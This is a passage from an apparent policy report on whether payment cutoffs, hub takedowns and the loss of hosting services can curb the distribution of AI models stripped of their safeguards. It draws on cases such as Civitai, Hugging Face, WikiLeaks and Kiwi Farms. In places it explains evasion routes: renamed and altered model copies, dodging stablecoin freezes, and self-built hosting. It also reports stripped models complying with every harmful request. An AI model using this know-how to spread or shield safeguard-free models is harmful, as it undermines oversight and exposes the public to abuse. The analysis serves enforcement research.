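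Karami and colleagues also followed 23 booters as PayPal closed their accounts. The average account lasted about eight days before the campaign and about three during it. Seven of the booters shut down. Many others kept opening PayPal accounts even after losing the money in earlier ones, which suggests that Bitcoin brought in less.

Booters now commonly take cryptocurrency, and more people know how to buy it than in 2015, so a larger share of customers would probably switch to it today. However, there is no equally detailed study of a recent case.

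### WikiLeaks after the card blockade

In December 2010 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. PayPal, Bank of America and Western Union also cut it off. American officials had pressed companies to drop WikiLeaks even though no court had found that it broke the law, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a non-profit that defends journalists. In a statement quoted in Truthdig's *WikiLeaks Goes Into Emergency Triage Mode*, WikiLeaks said the US government had found no lawful grounds for a blockade.

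WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange, said donations fell from €100,000 a month to between €6,000 and €7,000. Datamation's *WikiLeaks Suspends Publishing to Fight Financial Blockade* (2011) gives the lower figure as a yearly total, probably by mistake. A fall to €6,500 a month would be 93.5%, close to the 95% loss of revenue that The Christian Science Monitor's *Wikilieaks says financial 'blockade' could put it out of business* reports. WikiLeaks said it needed $3.5 million for the following year, and in October 2011 it stopped publishing to focus on raising money, according to DW's *Silenced* (2011).

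By then WikiLeaks was accepting Bitcoin, as well as cheques, mailed cash, bank deposits and MoneyGram transfers, iTnews reported. Together these brought in only a small fraction of what cards had. Few people owned Bitcoin in 2011. COINTURK NEWS recounts that its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had warned against drawing WikiLeaks' enemies to such a young network.

WikiLeaks survived partly because other organisations helped it. From 2012 the Freedom of the Press Foundation collected donations on its behalf, so supporters did not have to pay WikiLeaks directly. The Bitcoin it kept also rose in value, and in 2017 Assange claimed a return of more than 50,000%. A developer who accepts cryptocurrency today can't count on similar luck.

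An exchange can drop a customer much as a bank can. In April 2018 Coinbase, a large American exchange, cut off WikiLeaks' online shop (Fortune, 2018). The shop could still receive Bitcoin but had to find another way to turn it into dollars.

### Civitai's months without cards

Civitai used its last days of card payments in May 2025 to sell annual memberships and large packs of Buzz. It planned to accept major cryptocurrencies that week and American bank transfers the next. It expected card payments to return within a month, but they took almost five. In the meantime, monthly members could not renew and dropped to free accounts. Civitai also expected to pay its creators less, because the pool it paid them from depended on its revenue.

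Civitai has not published how much revenue it lost. The loss may have been smaller than the 53% fall in Buzz buyers, because some customers had stocked up in May and did not need to buy in September. The remaining buyers could use gift cards as well as cryptocurrency, so the share of customers who switched to cryptocurrency was probably well below half.

The company built a separate site just to regain card payments, which suggests that cryptocurrency was not bringing in enough money. The mature site, which Sogni describes as cryptocurrency-only, was still getting new features in the autumn of 2026, according to Releasebot, so a site can evidently last for months without cards. But this site has a sister site that takes cards, and its customers have few places to buy the same thing with a card.

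### Stablecoins and the power to freeze them

Bitcoin's price can fall sharply between a customer's payment and the seller's next computing bill. A stablecoin pegged to the dollar removes most of that risk, so it suits a small business better. But it has an issuer, which a government can pressure.

On the Ethereum blockchain, for example, Tether controls the program that processes transfers of its stablecoin, USDT. Before each transfer, the program checks whether the sending wallet is on a blacklist. If it is, the transfer fails, and the owner can still see the coins but cannot move them. Tether can blacklist a wallet without help from the owner's bank or exchange.

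Garantex lost access to some of its funds this way in March 2025. On 9 November 2026, Tether simultaneously blocked five wallets holding $24.35 million (EconoTimes, *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT*, 2026). After a theft from the exchange Binance in October, Tether and Circle, the second-largest issuer, froze about $2.4 billion within hours (Daodu, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, 2026).

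Some of the wallets frozen in October did not belong to the thieves. Daodu warns that an issuer may freeze a wallet just because stolen coins have passed through it. A developer who accepts stablecoins from strangers therefore risks a freeze with every payment.

A stablecoin issuer has even less reason than a bank to defend a small developer, because it earns no fee from him and may not know who he is. If a government sent Tether a list of wallets belonging to people who sell models with their safeguards removed, Tether could freeze them in minutes. The developer could protect himself by swapping stablecoins for Bitcoin as soon as they arrived, or by using a coin whose issuer ignores American requests, but either choice would bring back some of the inconvenience that stablecoins remove.

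### Tracing and the terrorist record

Companies such as Chainalysis trace cryptocurrency by grouping wallets that seem to have the same owner and linking the groups to known exchanges, criminals or sanctioned firms. Chainalysis estimated that illicit wallets received at least $154 billion in 2025. It attributed most of that year's increase to sanctioned entities and estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit volume.

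These companies sell tracing tools to governments, banks and exchanges, so they benefit if crime looks both widespread and traceable. Outsiders cannot fully check which wallets they count, and their totals can include the same money more than once as it moves between wallets. Most of the sanctioned volume comes from states and large exchanges. That volume shows that cryptocurrency can carry huge sums despite sanctions, but not that a small seller's customers will use it.

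Terrorist fundraising is closer in scale to a developer's donation page. Hamas's armed wing began asking for Bitcoin donations in January 2019, but told supporters to stop in April 2023 because it feared for their safety as prosecutions increased. Anyone can look up the payments to a published Bitcoin address, and an exchange can often tell the police which customer sent them.

How much such groups raised is disputed. In October 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that wallets linked to Hamas had received about $41 million over roughly two years, and those linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad as much as $93 million. The tracing company Elliptic, which had supplied some of the data, replied that such wallets could belong to brokers with many other customers, and that a prominent public appeal after the 7 October attacks had raised only $21,000. In March 2025 American prosecutors seized about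 $200,000 from a Hamas fundraising scheme that had laundered more than $1.5 million in cryptocurrency since October 2024. This meant that either Hamas had reversed its decision to stop such fundraising or some of its fundraisers had ignored it.

Supporters of an AI developer face less legal risk, because giving money to someone who alters models is generally legal. That would change if a government designated the developer. Until then, the public record of transactions mainly threatens the developer's anonymity. As with cards, an investigator could make a test purchase, follow the coins to an exchange and ask it, through a court, who withdrew the money. Coins such as Monero hide this trail, but several large exchanges have stopped trading them.

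### Which developers can manage without cards

Cryptocurrency works best for a developer with a few committed customers. Suppose a service rents one H100 around the clock at $2.60 an hour, or about $1,900 a month. It needs 95 subscribers at $20 each to cover the rent. If it had 150 and kept 47% of them after losing card payments, as Civitai did with its buyers, it would have 70 left and lose about $500 a month. A service with ten business customers paying $300 each could lose three and still cover the rent. Business customers also have more reason to learn to pay in cryptocurrency, because they need the service and may not find it elsewhere.

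Subscriptions are another difficulty for mass-market sites. A seller can charge a saved card every month until the customer cancels, but a customer paying in cryptocurrency usually has to approve each payment and may not bother. Venice.ai could therefore lose casual subscribers even if most of them already owned cryptocurrency.

Pressure on card companies can therefore shrink a popular paid service considerably, but it has little effect on a hobbyist with small costs. The three-hour fine-tuning job on eight H100s costs about $62. One or two supporters could send that much in Bitcoin, and the hobbyist could spend it on Vast.ai.

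## Removing models from Hugging Face and Civitai

A hobbyist who pays for compute with Bitcoin still needs somewhere to publish the model. Most choose Hugging Face, or Civitai if the model makes images. Either hub can delete a model within minutes, without going to court or learning the uploader's real name. But anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps their copy and can upload it again.

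### What a hub adds to a file

In the early days of open models, people posted model files anywhere, and a model built with one programming framework often would not work in another. Gorwa and Veale (2024) write in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that Hugging Face became popular partly by solving these problems. Its free software library works with the leading frameworks and makes it easy to download and fine-tune a model. Visitors can also try many models in a browser.

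The hub pays for the traffic too. If 100,000 people download a 4-gigabyte model, the 400,000 gigabytes of traffic would cost $20,000 at $0.05 a gigabyte. Few hobbyists could afford that for a model they give away.

People who download a model from a stranger also need a reason to trust the file, because some model formats can carry malicious code. A hub shows how many people have downloaded the model, what they wrote about it and what else the uploader has published.

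### How concentrated the downloads are

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The most detailed study of what people download there, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), used records that the company helped to collect. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Those models were fewer than half of the 1.88 million then on the site but accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A sample of 2,875 popular models accounted for about half of downloads.

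Downloads are also concentrated among a few uploaders. A single community account that repackages other people's models received 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the last year of the study.

The study describes Hugging Face as the main global platform for open-weight models, but it does not compare Hugging Face with rival hubs, so it cannot show the company's share of all downloads. Gorwa and Veale listed eleven sites that hosted users' models in November 2023, and nine of them were wholly or partly American.

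Moderators could check a few thousand popular models by hand. But most of the models that worry governments are probably less popular than these, and even one malicious user can do harm with them.

### GPT-4chan and the first content rules

In June 2022 a Swiss researcher, Yannic Kilcher, published GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the board, where readers did not know that a machine was writing them. Anyone could download the model from Hugging Face or try it on the site.

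Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he disapproved of the experiment. He proposed keeping the model online if Kilcher added warnings and the site switched off the features that let people without technical skills use it. The staff then decided to block access completely. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, so the staff had to work out the rules while handling it.

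The company published a policy that August and expanded it in 2023. Among other things, it now bans malicious code and sexual content that the people shown did not consent to. Moderators can also restrict a model without deleting it, for example by making users accept conditions and share their contact details before they download it. Unlike deletion, this gives the uploader a list of people who have the model.

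Gorwa and Veale explain why such rules are hard to apply to models. A hub can judge a model by what its maker intended, by how people have misused it, or by what it could do. Intent is the easiest to judge, because the model's title and description often reveal it. Moderators need evidence from outside the site to learn about misuse, and they have to test a model to learn what it could do.

Early decisions were inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site took down several models that imitated President Xi Jinping singing but kept models that did the same with President Biden's voice. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing another program's ban on political uses.

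### Where Civitai's banned models went

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies. The ban is probably the best-documented test of what removal achieves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by December 2024 Civitai hosted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads in total. Some depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models, 96% imitated women.

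A few prolific people made most of these models. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded any, 1,397 had uploaded only one. The other half supplied 96% of the models, and one account supplied 975. The uploaders were not doing it for money, since tips for all the models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model.

After the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Volunteers had already begun organising on Discord to save them. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had reported more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 there the previous December, but they had looked at just two families of models and excluded models with few downloads.

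The volunteers gave the copies names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. They also built a website that matched each deleted Civitai model to its new location.

About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The rest may still exist on people's own computers or on other sites, and the volunteers had not finished. They probably saved the most popular models first, in which case that tenth would account for much more than a tenth of earlier downloads.

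Hugging Face could have found exact copies without relying on their names. Civitai identifies each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes. A hub that had the hashes of Civitai's deleted models could automatically check every upload against them. Uploaders could get around the check by altering the files, but they would have to alter thousands and then update their index.

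Hugging Face seems to have relied on complaints instead. When reporters sent it a list of pornographic celebrity models in July 2025, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded most of the archive. Banning them would probably have achieved more than deleting models, because people who kept their accounts could upload more.

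### Tools that run on Hugging Face's computers

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", small applications that let users run models from a browser. Many Spaces run on the company's own hardware. If the company removes one, users who don't know how to run the model themselves immediately lose access to it.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined these tools in the summer of 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) report asking the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so in response to a plain request. The researchers also used an AI model to review the code of nearly 500 Spaces and found that 3% checked the images they produced and none checked what users asked for.

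To learn what people wanted, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in a week. An AI classifier judged 73% to be sexual, and most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, that person was a child.

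Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a minimum, because they had not advertised their tools as sexual. But it may also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may try again with new wording, and the researchers had no record of how many requests came from the same person. Even if the true share were half as large, these tools would still have a serious abuse problem.

Hugging Face reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform, because other people write the code for each Space. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied in August, in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, that the company could test the tools directly. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time, 83% used Gradio, which lets other software send requests to the Spaces automatically. Hugging Face has owned Gradio since 2021.

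The researchers built a system that submits a test photograph to a Space and checks whether the result shows the same face on an undressed body. It found several that did. The system can make mistakes, and it misses tools that create a celebrity's likeness without a photograph, but it shows that Hugging Face could screen most of these Spaces before promoting them.

### Safeguard-stripped models

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The true number was probably higher, because by early March 10a Labs had already found 11,635 originals and repackaged copies using a classifier instead of tags.

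In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Models from other accounts that were openly described as built for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently.

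The hub's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, but not models that merely answer every request. The decision to remove this model was easy because its purpose was in its name.

A hub could test models instead of relying on their names. If sending 100 harmful requests to a small language model took five minutes on an H100, testing 10,000 such models would take about 830 chip-hours and cost roughly $2,200 at $2.60 an hour. Large models would cost more to test, but a company the size of Hugging Face could afford it.

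Deciding what to do with the results is harder, because a hub that removed every model that failed would lose many legitimate ones. Many models would fail because nobody had trained them to refuse, including unfinished models that researchers use as a starting point. Security teams also use models without safeguards to test their own defences.

Stokel-Walker reports arguments for and against removal. A developer of a tool that strips safeguards says the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine" and that many users have harmless purposes. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the altered model to everyone. The case for removal is stronger for the most capable models. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12%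 of attempts and that, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request.

### Regulators and legislators

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, responded quickly to the AI Forensics report by referring Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator and the French police's reporting service for illegal content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

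In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, once EU governments had formally adopted it. It targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who misuse them. An anonymous developer of a Space is hard to fine, and the hub that runs the Space is not clearly in either group. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar point about tools that never become apps.

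Regulators may still have some power over the hub. Gorwa and Veale, writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, noted that product-safety law would let regulators order intermediaries to take things down. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires hubs to apply their own rules fairly. But its strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide by Nvidia's count, so it probably falls short, even though the law also counts some visitors without accounts.

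Britain was also moving to ban "nudify" apps in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*). A 1978 British child-protection statute already covers data that can be converted into an indecent image of a child, and Gorwa and Veale think a generative model could count as such data in some circumstances. Prosecutors would not need a new law to threaten a hub that knowingly hosted such a model.

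American pressure has been weaker. On 30 July Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue to ask how many such tools Hugging Face had found and removed, and whether it had ever tried to filter requests (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked for a reply by 20 August but, as the committee's senior minority-party member, could not compel one by herself. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply. A 2025 federal law requires websites to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it does not cover the models that make them.

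A general ban on open-weight models would put far more pressure on hubs, but the US government had decided against one by September. The debate has continued. In November, *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asked what a ban would look like and whether a government could carry it out. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a recent essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need these models to resist authoritarian governments.

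### Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

The Justice Department is asking whether the Hugging Face deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, attributes this to two unnamed Reuters sources. Merger law concerns competition, so the department could not openly make approval depend on deleting certain models, but a company waiting for approval still has good reason not to annoy the government.

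Once the sale is complete, governments will have more leverage over the hub. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a provider's worldwide revenue. If a hub earned $200 million a year, the largest fine would be $12 million. Nvidia's revenue exceeded $200 billion in its last financial year, so if regulators could count the parent company's revenue, the limit would be more than $12 billion, nearly the price of Hugging Face. The US government also decides where Nvidia may sell its best chips. In the supplier's model, the size of the penalty, *F*, would be much larger.

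Nvidia would also be better able to fight back than an independent hub, because it has more money for lawyers and lobbying. It profits when people run open models on its chips, and Huang co-authored the open letter defending open weights, which hundreds of companies signed. He would probably resist a broad demand to stop hosting open-weight models, but he has little reason to defend tools that digitally undress people or models advertised for hacking.

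A publicly traded owner would therefore probably be easier to pressure over a narrow and embarrassing category of models, but harder to pressure over open models in general. It might also remove too much, as banks do. But if Nvidia deleted a competitor's models along with the dangerous ones, it would give the Justice Department the evidence of unfair conduct it is looking for.

### ModelScope and the BitTorrent archives

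ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2022, is an obvious alternative for developers whom Hugging Face bans. China blocks Hugging Face, so Chinese developers need a hub of their own. American threats would have less effect on ModelScope, but the Chinese authorities could have a model removed quickly. Chinese law also forbids pornography and many kinds of political speech, so makers of sexual image models would gain little by moving there.

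Archives that use BitTorrent have no central store of files to shut down. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads it can pass pieces on to others. Members use a coordinating website to find out who has which pieces. A file remains available as long as members collectively keep every piece online.

Alvy (2026), writing on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, describes one of several such archives. Members apply to join and earn credits for sharing files. They earn four times the basic rate for a model with only one remaining copy, which gives them a reason to keep unpopular files available. The archive also publishes a signed catalogue so that others could rebuild the network if its website disappeared.

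These archives are still small. One listed 33 entries on 30 November 2026, totalling about 936 gigabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. A single uncompressed copy of GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes.

These archives are small partly because Hugging Face still hosts nearly everything, so few people need them. They could grow quickly if that changed, as the Civitai volunteers showed. An archive could be useful without holding 3 million models, because fewer than 3,000 account for half of Hugging Face's downloads. But it would need enough members with large drives and fast connections who were willing to leave their computers running.

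### What a hidden copy loses

| | Searchable model on a hub | Renamed copy on a hub | Copy in a BitTorrent archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people find it | Search, rankings and links from other models | A separate index or a chat group | The archive's catalogue |
| How they judge it | Downloads, comments and the uploader's history | The index's description | A check against the original file |
| Who keeps it online | The hub | The hub, until it notices | Members who share it |
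| How to remove it | Ask the hub | Identify the copy, then ask the hub | Reach every member who has it |

A hidden copy works as well as the original, so removal does little to stop someone who already knows what they want. It has more effect on people who would have found the model while browsing. Civitai's celebrity models averaged more than 400 downloads each when anyone could search for them. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the renamed copies, but people have to learn that the index exists before they can use it.

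BitTorrent also gives its users less privacy than a hub does. People sharing an archive can normally see the internet addresses of those they exchange pieces with, so an investigator could join and record the addresses. On a hub, only the company sees who downloads a public model.

Many people who published celebrity models on Civitai probably wanted attention or thanks from other users, and they get neither from a file called "Test model".

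Hiding a language model that has been stripped of its safeguards could also reduce the number of copies. If the original never appears in search results, fewer accounts will repackage it, and people with only a laptop may have no version they can run.

Deleting an original model does not delete its copies, so a hub would have more effect if it checked new models within hours. This applies particularly after the release of a much more capable base model, when few people yet have an altered version.

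## Cutting extremist websites off from hosting and protection services

A developer banned from the main hubs can still publish models on its own website. Extremist and harassment groups have long run their own sites, and campaigners have pressed the companies that keep those sites online to drop them. Four cases between 2017 and 2022 show what happens when the companies do so.

### The suppliers beneath a website

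| Supplier | What it does | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Server host | Stores the site and sends pages to visitors | Thousands |
| Domain registrar | Registers the site's name | Many, but a single registry controls each ending, such as .org |
| Protection service | Filters out floods of hostile traffic | A few large companies and some smaller ones |
| App store | Distributes phone apps | Two main ones outside China |
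| Network carrier | Carries traffic between networks | Many, but only about 15 at the top level |

Controversial sites need a protection service because their enemies can hire someone to flood them with traffic. Visitors connect to the protection company's servers, which block the hostile traffic and pass on the rest. Cloudflare, the best-known such company, carries about 20% of the world's web traffic, according to *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025). Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* points out that such a service also hides who hosts the site, so campaigners do not know where to complain. A site that loses its protection may therefore soon lose its host too.

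The top-level carriers, known as Tier-1 networks, can reach every other network without paying for the connection. If all of them discarded a site's traffic, most of the world could not visit that site.

A refusal of service usually hurts a website more when the supplier has few competitors. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that hundreds of hosting companies banned Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, between 2014 and 2019, but its activity kept growing. When its registrar dropped it in 2021, the forum had 14 days to find another and stayed online.

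Suppliers with few competitors may also be more reluctant to refuse a customer. The Greek organisation Harica is one of only two that issue security certificates for sites on the dark web, which people reach through software such as the Tor browser. In May 2023 Harica announced that it would revoke Kiwi Farms' certificates, but it postponed the decision the next day after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had.

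### The Daily Stormer and 8chan

In August 2017 the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer mocked a woman whom a white supremacist had killed at a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The site's registrar, GoDaddy, told it to leave. The site moved its registration to Google, which cancelled it the same day. Gizmodo (2017) reported that a Russian registrar then dropped the site at the request of Russia's telecoms regulator.

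Cloudflare also stopped serving the Daily Stormer. Its chief executive, Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. According to SiliconANGLE's *The Daily Stormer retreats to the dark web after being booted offline* (2017), the site found a new host on 18 August, but the host dropped it within hours. For most of that week, people could reach the site only through the dark web. BitMitigate, a small protection company, later accepted it as a customer.

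The message board 8chan went through a similar sequence in August 2019, after several far-right attackers turned out to have links to it. Cloudflare and the registrar Tucows withdrew their services, and 8chan moved to Epik, which by then owned BitMitigate. Epik was willing to serve both 8chan and the Daily Stormer, but it rented its servers from another company, Voxility. After a researcher pointed this out publicly, Voxility cut Epik off, which took down both sites, according to Rappler.

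8chan stayed offline for about three months. It returned as 8kun in November 2019, under the same owner, according to CREST, a British centre for security research.

### Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had about 2.3 million daily users in early January 2021. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was down for about six weeks, according to *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023).

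The researchers used data from people who had agreed to let the Nielsen company track their internet use. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe platforms but little or no Parler. For each group, they measured how the chance of visiting a platform on a given day changed after the shutdown:

effect of the shutdown = change among Parler users − change among the others

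The subtraction removes the influence of events that affected both groups, such as the Capitol attack. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the shutdown. Their behaviour beforehand suggests this assumption was reasonable.

| Effect on the chance of a daily visit | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
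| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |

Parler's users moved to sites such as Gab and Rumble, and the shutdown had no statistically significant effect on their use of fringe platforms overall. The samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest rise or fall. It also recorded whether people visited a site, not how long they stayed or what they posted.

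Apple let Parler back into its store that spring only after Parler agreed to stricter moderation. Apple could demand new rules because Parler needed it to reach iPhone users, much as the payment companies did with Civitai. Posts by existing users then became less toxic, according to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), although users shared more links to questionable sources.

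### Kiwi Farms in 2022

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms collect personal information about people they dislike and harass them, sometimes for years. In August 2022 armed officers went to the home of Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian trans activist, because of a false police report. On 22 August she began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop Kiwi Farms as a customer.

Cloudflare at first said it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion, but on 3 September it stopped protecting the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life. The Russian company DDoS-Guard took over and dropped the forum two days later. A third protection company left on 15 September, and the forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September. After it returned, the Tier-1 carrier Zayo blocked it on 23 October, and several other carriers intermittently did the same. The forum was down for another week, until its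 owner, Joshua Moon, routed its traffic through other networks.

Over several years, Vu and colleagues had copied about 10.1 million of the forum's public posts, going back to 2013. They also collected 525,000 messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of visits to six of its web addresses. They compared the two months before Cloudflare's withdrawal with the four months after it.

Visits to the forum doubled the day after the withdrawal, but the increase lasted only a few days. As each address stopped working, visitors moved to another. By 22 October nearly all visitors were back at the main address, but there were about half as many as before. Posts, discussion threads and active users also fell by about half. The forum's main rival did not gain significantly, and the Telegram channels became quieter once the forum returned.

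The forum was completely offline for 15 of the 120 days from 3 September to the end of the year, over two outages. If activity was half its former level on the other 105 days, the drop in membership eliminated about 52 days' worth of posts at the former rate, more than three times as many as the outages did.

Vu and colleagues also report that 87% of casual users left, while about half of the core members stayed. These figures exaggerate the effect, so the fall in daily activity is better evidence. The figures seem to include everyone who had posted since 2013, because the 5,159 core and 52,430 casual users add up to the forum's entire past membership. Many of them must have stopped posting years earlier.

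In the 2023 talk *Reverse engineering hate*, Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who helped lead the campaign against the forum, argued that the study's four months were too short to judge a process that takes years, and that some apparent newcomers were probably old members who had lost their passwords. Vu and colleagues had looked for returning members by comparing usernames and found only 83 among 1,571 new accounts, but this method would miss anyone who chose a completely different name.

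According to the talk, 12 volunteers got 42 providers to drop Kiwi Farms in 16 months. They spent thousands of hours and about £100,000 on litigation, or roughly £2,400 per provider, not counting free legal help. They usually had to complain to one company, wait at least a week, and then complain to that company's own supplier.

### Kiwi Farms since 2023

Moon replaced the services he had lost with his own equipment. He moved about seven terabytes of content to new storage, placed servers in several countries and wrote his own protection software. Fong-Jones told BuzzFeed News that Moon had to "duct-tape together his own version of Cloudflare". An ordinary site uses three to five providers at most, according to Fong-Jones, while Kiwi Farms obtained each service separately, often through shell companies.

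The carriers' blocks did not last. Moon asked forum members who were customers of the carriers to complain, and by mid-January 2023 he reported that no Tier-1 network was still blocking the site. The forum had more outages that year and operated mainly on the dark web from May to July. In late July it still had no stable address on the ordinary web.

By the end of 2025, Kiwi Farms was running on both the ordinary web and the dark web. When a failure at Cloudflare took down X and ChatGPT for several hours that November, Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen considers the site's new system fragile but believes Moon learned from losing Cloudflare how to manage without it. Yen expects few other sites to have the skill or determination to do the same.

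The forum's present size is uncertain because nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurements. Vu and colleagues say the forum recovered quickly from later interruptions and at one point regained its earlier level of activity, so the fall by half may not have lasted.

Governments have not closed Kiwi Farms either. In 2025, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ordered the site to assess its risk of illegal content. The companies behind Kiwi Farms and the message board 4chan sued Ofcom in the United States, according to the BBC's *4chan launches legal action against Ofcom in US*. The court dismissed the case but suggested that Ofcom would struggle to enforce a fine there.

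In October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that Ofcom might have to accept not recovering such money if foreign courts blocked it. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) treats this as an admission of defeat, but Byrne is the sites' lawyer. He expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for powers to block foreign sites in Britain more quickly, though users could get around such blocks with software that hides their location.

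### Members who move elsewhere

A site that loses half its users may still do more harm if the remaining members become more extreme. At Kiwi Farms, an automated classifier rated newcomers' posts about twice as toxic as usual for the first two weeks, after which they gradually fell to the same level as everyone else's. Existing members' posts became more toxic for only a few days.

Evidence from other communities is mixed. Vu and colleagues cite studies in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more toxic on Gab, and members of a banned pro-Trump section of Reddit posted less on their new site but used harsher language. Telegram grew very quickly around the time large social networks banned many far-right users. Researchers find it harder to track people there, according to *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*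 (2024).

*The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found no substantial rise in toxicity among heavier users of Gettr, a fringe alternative to Twitter. People who used both sites were more toxic on Twitter, where they could argue with opponents. Some of the apparent radicalisation elsewhere may also reflect who moves, since the most committed members are the most likely to follow a group to a new site.

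### A forum, a model file and a running model

A forum has to be online every day because its members come to read new posts and reply to each other. A model file needs to be available only long enough for people to download it. The few hours that the Daily Stormer spent on its new host in August 2017 were of little use to a news site, but they would have been enough to distribute a small AI model. A server with a connection of one gigabit per second can send 0.125 gigabytes a second. In four hours it could send:

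0.125 × 14,400 = 1,800 gigabytes, or 450 copies of a 4-gigabyte model

Suppliers would therefore have to act much faster against a model than they did against Kiwi Farms. The forum's first long outage came 28 days after Sorrenti's campaign began, so if a developer had published a model on the first day, anyone who wanted it would have had four weeks to download it. Vu and colleagues think a regulator would be much slower than that campaign if it needed a court order for each company.

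Losing a protection service may also matter less to an AI developer. Kiwi Farms needed one because some of its many enemies attacked it repeatedly. A hobbyist's download page might attract no attacks, and then an ordinary server would be enough.

Arresting or wearing down the person responsible might also achieve less with an AI model than with a forum. Vu and colleagues conclude that taking services away from a forum is unlikely to work well unless someone also stops its main operator. Moon kept Kiwi Farms running largely by himself, so the forum might have closed if he had given up. But anyone who has a copy of a model can republish it without the original developer's skills or consent.

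A group that takes requests and regularly publishes new models is more like a forum, because it needs a place where people can find it. An outage would not destroy its earlier models, but the group might lose contact with casual users, as Kiwi Farms probably did. Its core members could keep in touch through a chat service, much as the Civitai volunteers used Discord.

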